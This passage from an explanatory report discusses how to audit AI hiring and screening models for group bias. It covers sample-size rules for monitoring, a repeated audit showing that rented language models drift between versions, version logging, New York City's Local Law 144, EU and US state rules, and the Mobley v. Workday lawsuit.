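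An auditor who doesn't know what each team received would then test the corrected models on new applicants with accurate labels. The main result would be the change in the gap between the groups' true positive rates, which can be measured because the researchers know which applicants are suitable. The auditor would also report selection rates, overall accuracy and any new disparity between other groups. The researchers should record the hours each team spent, including an estimate of the time needed to create the provenance records, because otherwise they could underestimate the work required for a small benefit.

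The trial would have to be much larger than Boyd's. If 33% of teams without a record and 64% of teams with one found the right cause, the same shares as in her experiment, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer teams if each worked on several copies, some with a record and some without, though a team might learn from one copy what to look for in the next.

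A second stage could test whether companies correct real faults. Success on planted faults would not show this, because a team in an experiment has no product deadline or legal department. A group of employers that already planned to introduce provenance records could do so one department at a time, in random order. Departments still waiting would serve as the comparison, and nobody would have to withhold a record that already existed. Auditors would examine every department's models on the same dates, count the corrections put into use for real applicants, and measure the gaps again six months later.

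Provenance records would probably help most when a few managers have given biased ratings, because the ratings themselves don't show who gave them. They should help least when the model was trained to predict the wrong thing, because a team can see what the model predicts by reading its training code.

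## Keeping an audit valid when models change

Suppose new raters correct the screening company's 60 wrong labels, and the retrained model passes 40% of each group in the company's old data. That result is encouraging, but the company used the same data to choose the correction. It still needs to test the model on people whose data it didn't use for that choice, and to keep testing it as the applicants and the software change.

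### Testing a correction again

If the company tried several corrections and kept the one with the smallest measured gap, its measurements probably overstate how well that correction works. Suppose it tried ten corrections that each leave a true gap of 6 percentage points, and tested each on a different sample of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Chance would typically shift each measured gap by 2.6 points, so the smallest of the ten would average about 2 points. The company would choose that correction and report a gap of 2 points, but the gap among next year's applicants would be about 6.

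The new test should use the original measure, counted in the original way, unlike IBM's test of its own corrected product. It should also cover groups that the correction didn't target. If younger applicants have studied abroad more often than older ones, a model that learns to give more weight to foreign study may pass fewer people over 50. Chand and colleagues found that side effects like this are common in language models.

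### How many applicants a check needs

The company can then monitor the model with a simple rule. Every four months it counts how many people from each group applied and how many passed, and calculates z as in the outcome audit. If z is 1.96 or more in either direction, it investigates. The four-month interval comes from the number of applicants a check needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/2 + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

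Here n is the number of applicants from group B, and p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for groups A and B that the company wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of checks, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The first term is divided by 2 because group A has twice as many applicants. To detect a return to the old rates of 40% and 28%, the company needs 7.84 × 0.3216 / 0.0144, or about 175 applicants from group B, which will take roughly four months to collect.

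Smaller gaps take longer to find. If group B's rate fell only to 32%, an impact ratio of 0.8, the company would need 414 applicants from group B, which would take ten months to collect. A four-month check would detect the drop only about 43% of the time, so the company should also test each full year of data. For a subgroup with 50 applicants a year, it would have to wait more than five years. A company hiring for many jobs needs enough applicants for each job, because pooling applicants across jobs hid gaps in the pymetrics records.

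With three checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The first response to an alarm should therefore be something that takes little effort, such as looking for recent changes to the model and repeating the correspondence experiment.

The company could run that experiment before a new model screens anyone, using matched pairs made from last year's 1,500 applications. The number of pairs needed is roughly 7.84 times the share of pairs in which the name changes the decision, divided by the square of the effect. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, names changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,100 pairs would be enough to detect an effect of 2 percentage points. The company would still need the outcome counts to catch skew that doesn't come from names.

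Gaps can also change without an announced correction. Galdón-Clavell found that the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates at Barcelona's employment agency fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The candidates, the analysts' habits or the search platform could have changed in that time. An auditor who relied on the 2017 figure in 2022 would have reported a gap five times too large.

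### One audit, three rounds

When a company rents a language model, the provider can change the model at any time, which makes it harder to keep an audit valid. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured the effect of such changes by repeating the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

Each model played the part of a venture capital fund. It read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins, such as French, Han Chinese or Roma. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half a lower-ranked university in the same countries (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 36 names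 and six universities gave 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times.

The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, Facchini tested their successors, the one original model still available, and a model from Anthropic. The third round, five weeks later, used five more pitches from other industries.

Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in every round. In the last round, this preference was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how much more elite-university founders received on average for the original pitch, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

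| Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it | Extra for elite founders | Same, successor in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available, but its results had changed; shutdown set for January 2027 | €16,950, then €12,966 a year later | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down in June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the service that Facchini used | €31,421 | €75,055 |
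| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired in May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

So none of the four models was still available as the first audit had recorded it. GPT-4.1 is the most instructive case because Facchini requested it under the same dated name with an identical prompt. Its preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and a preference for French over White American names disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects shows that the overall pattern changed by more than chance would explain. No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as the sample rather than the thousands of requests. Five weeks later the elite preference was almost exactly the same size, so ordinary variation between runs is less likely to explain the change over the year.

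An audit of DeepSeek's successor could reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure used. Among founders who received money, the extra amount for elite founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who repeated only that measurement would have reported that the gap had shrunk by about two-thirds. But the new model funded elite founders about 91% of the time, up from 62%, while the rate for other founders hardly changed. The difference in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, and the total gap more than doubled. This is the only change in the elite preference between a model and its successor that remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons Facchini made.

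The study has important limits. Education isn't a protected trait, and Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair. The main hypotheses took their final form only after the first two rounds. Facchini also retested each model only once, five weeks later, so sudden changes are hard to interpret. For Claude Fable 5.1, the extra amount for elite founders nearly doubled, from €36,709 to about €71,000, although the model's name and settings were the same. This could have been a lasting change or an unusual run.

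Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias but that the evidence applies only to one model on one date, and recommends auditing the class. That would work for a preference that every model shares, but less well for race in hiring, where older and newer models have favoured different groups. An auditor can't assume that a new model has the same bias as its predecessor, or that it would repeat its predecessor's good audit result.

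### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a rented model can change while someone is using it. One is version drift, in which the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model.

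In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model itself. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, so a company that had audited 3.7 in September could have been using 3.8 without noticing. Google announced the switch in its online changelog.

An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell the two kinds of drift apart. GPT-4.1's results might have changed because OpenAI altered its infrastructure or because it replaced the model without announcing it. Either way, the employer has to repeat the audit.

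Providers don't always give much notice before retiring a model. Facchini read the public policies and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. The promised notice ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each had a six-month policy but gave three months' notice for the audited models. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. One person classified the documents, with help from a language model, and large customers may negotiate better terms. Even so, an ordinary customer can't count on a stable model for a year.

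Companies can avoid most of this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, since they then decide when it changes. Otherwise, they need to record what they used.

### A record of versions

With every score, the company should save the date, the model it requested, the model name returned, any fingerprint (a code some providers return to identify the system's configuration), the settings, and the exact prompt. An entry might read "application 1182, 3 March, model X requested, model X returned, prompt 6, score 71, passed". If an auditor later finds a problem with one version, the company can identify every applicant it rejected using that version and reconsider them.

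Facchini's own study lacked one such detail, because the software didn't save the name of the model that answered in the first round. Billing records later supplied the names of three models. No bill survived for GPT-4.1, so only the old code shows which model Facchini had requested. The exact prompts did survive, which ruled out a change of wording as the explanation for the new results.

The company also needs a log of changes and a rule that certain entries trigger a new audit. These include a retirement notice, a redirect, a new fingerprint, a revised prompt and a different cutoff. Someone has to read the providers' announcements, because a redirect may appear nowhere else. Even a well-kept log will miss unannounced changes. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same model name in both rounds although its results changed, so the company still needs the four-monthly counts.

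A version record shows which model judged an applicant and whether an audit covers that model, but not why the model favours some applicants. A record of the training data may help explain that, but it wouldn't show that the provider installed a new safety filter last week. The company can keep the version record itself, even when the model's training data is secret. For a model the company trains itself, the tags on its ratings would link the two records.

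### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law requiring audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers in the city can use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions only if it has had an independent audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum score.

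*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one of them would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

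The impact ratios in those reports are weak evidence about hiring tools in general. They are mostly reassuring, with 96% above 0.8, but employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for a missing audit can't exceed $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the tools could often have failed the four-fifths rule depending on those applicants' demographics. Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. For tools that give scores, the law requires audits to report the share of each group that scored above the median. Two groups could have equal shares above the median even if nearly everyone in the top 5% came from one group,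 and an employer might interview only that top 5%.

Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. Checking whether a gap has grown requires both audits. The researchers saved permanent copies, but the city kept no public collection of audits.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

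Even with better enforcement, an audit could go out of date while it still counted. An employer who audited GPT-4.1 in September 2025 could have relied on the result until September 2026, although the model's behaviour had changed by then. For rented models, requiring a new audit whenever the model changes, and at least once a year, would work better than an annual deadline alone.

### Europe and the US states

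The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires its suppliers to monitor it after sale. Continuous monitoring suits changing models better than a yearly check. But a supplier that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model would have to monitor a model it doesn't control, and Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model. According to Galdón-Clavell, the EU has postponed the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

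European law also has no numerical benchmark like the four-fifths rule. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Such standards are voluntary, but once the EU lists one in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The final text could therefore matter a great deal, particularly if it specifies which changes call for a new test.

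US states have mostly regulated the results of hiring software instead of requiring a particular audit. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes several of these laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may take bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. From October 2027, Connecticut will also require employers to disclose a tool's purpose, trade name and the kinds of data it uses. Colorado replaced its own AI law in May 2026. California's regulators say existing discrimination law already covers automated tools, and legislators were considering new testing requirements in July (PYMNTS,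 *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a closely watched US case over hiring software, depends partly on missing records. Mobley sued in 2023 after employers that used Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that the allegations are false and that its tools assess only qualifications.

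More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse to let applicants sue together over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It says two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Of the employers named in the applicants' statements, 112 had enabled a feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both. Workday also says the data exchanged in the case doesn't include age. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on them.

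A log of which feature scored each application, and in which version, would show who belongs in the group. The court would also need the recruiters' decisions to establish that a low score caused a rejection. Comparing the selection rates of older and younger applicants requires knowing their ages.

### Who lacks access to what

No single party in these cases has everything an audit needs. The table shows what each usually lacks and what a law or contract could require it to provide.

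| | Usually lacks | Could be required to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the tool or model | Applicants' group membership; who was hired and how they performed | The version behind each score; notice of changes; access to old and new versions for testing; labelling and training details, in confidence |
| Employer | The model's workings and training data; warning of changes | Prompts, settings and cutoffs; scores and decisions for each job; group data where applicants have given it |
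| Auditor | Anything that the vendor and employer withhold; earlier versions | A dated report naming the version, jobs and period covered, with counts of missing data, kept at a permanent address |

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, partly because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. But employers and their auditors usually cannot inspect the vendor's software or training data, as Wright and colleagues point out. The law also leaves the auditor to work out how to get access and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Employers can try to negotiate for access and evidence in their contracts, but a small company has little bargaining power over a large vendor, so a legal duty on vendors would help small employers most.

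Access to the old and new versions at the same time would be especially useful. Of Facchini's four pairs of models, only OpenAI's were both available on the same day. For the other three, Facchini could not separate the new model's effect from other changes during the year. If providers kept the old model running for a month after releasing its replacement, an employer could give both the same applications and compare the results before switching. This would cost providers money, and an urgent safety fix shouldn't have to wait for an audit. The provider could release such a fix at once and tell its customers the same day, so they know to test again.
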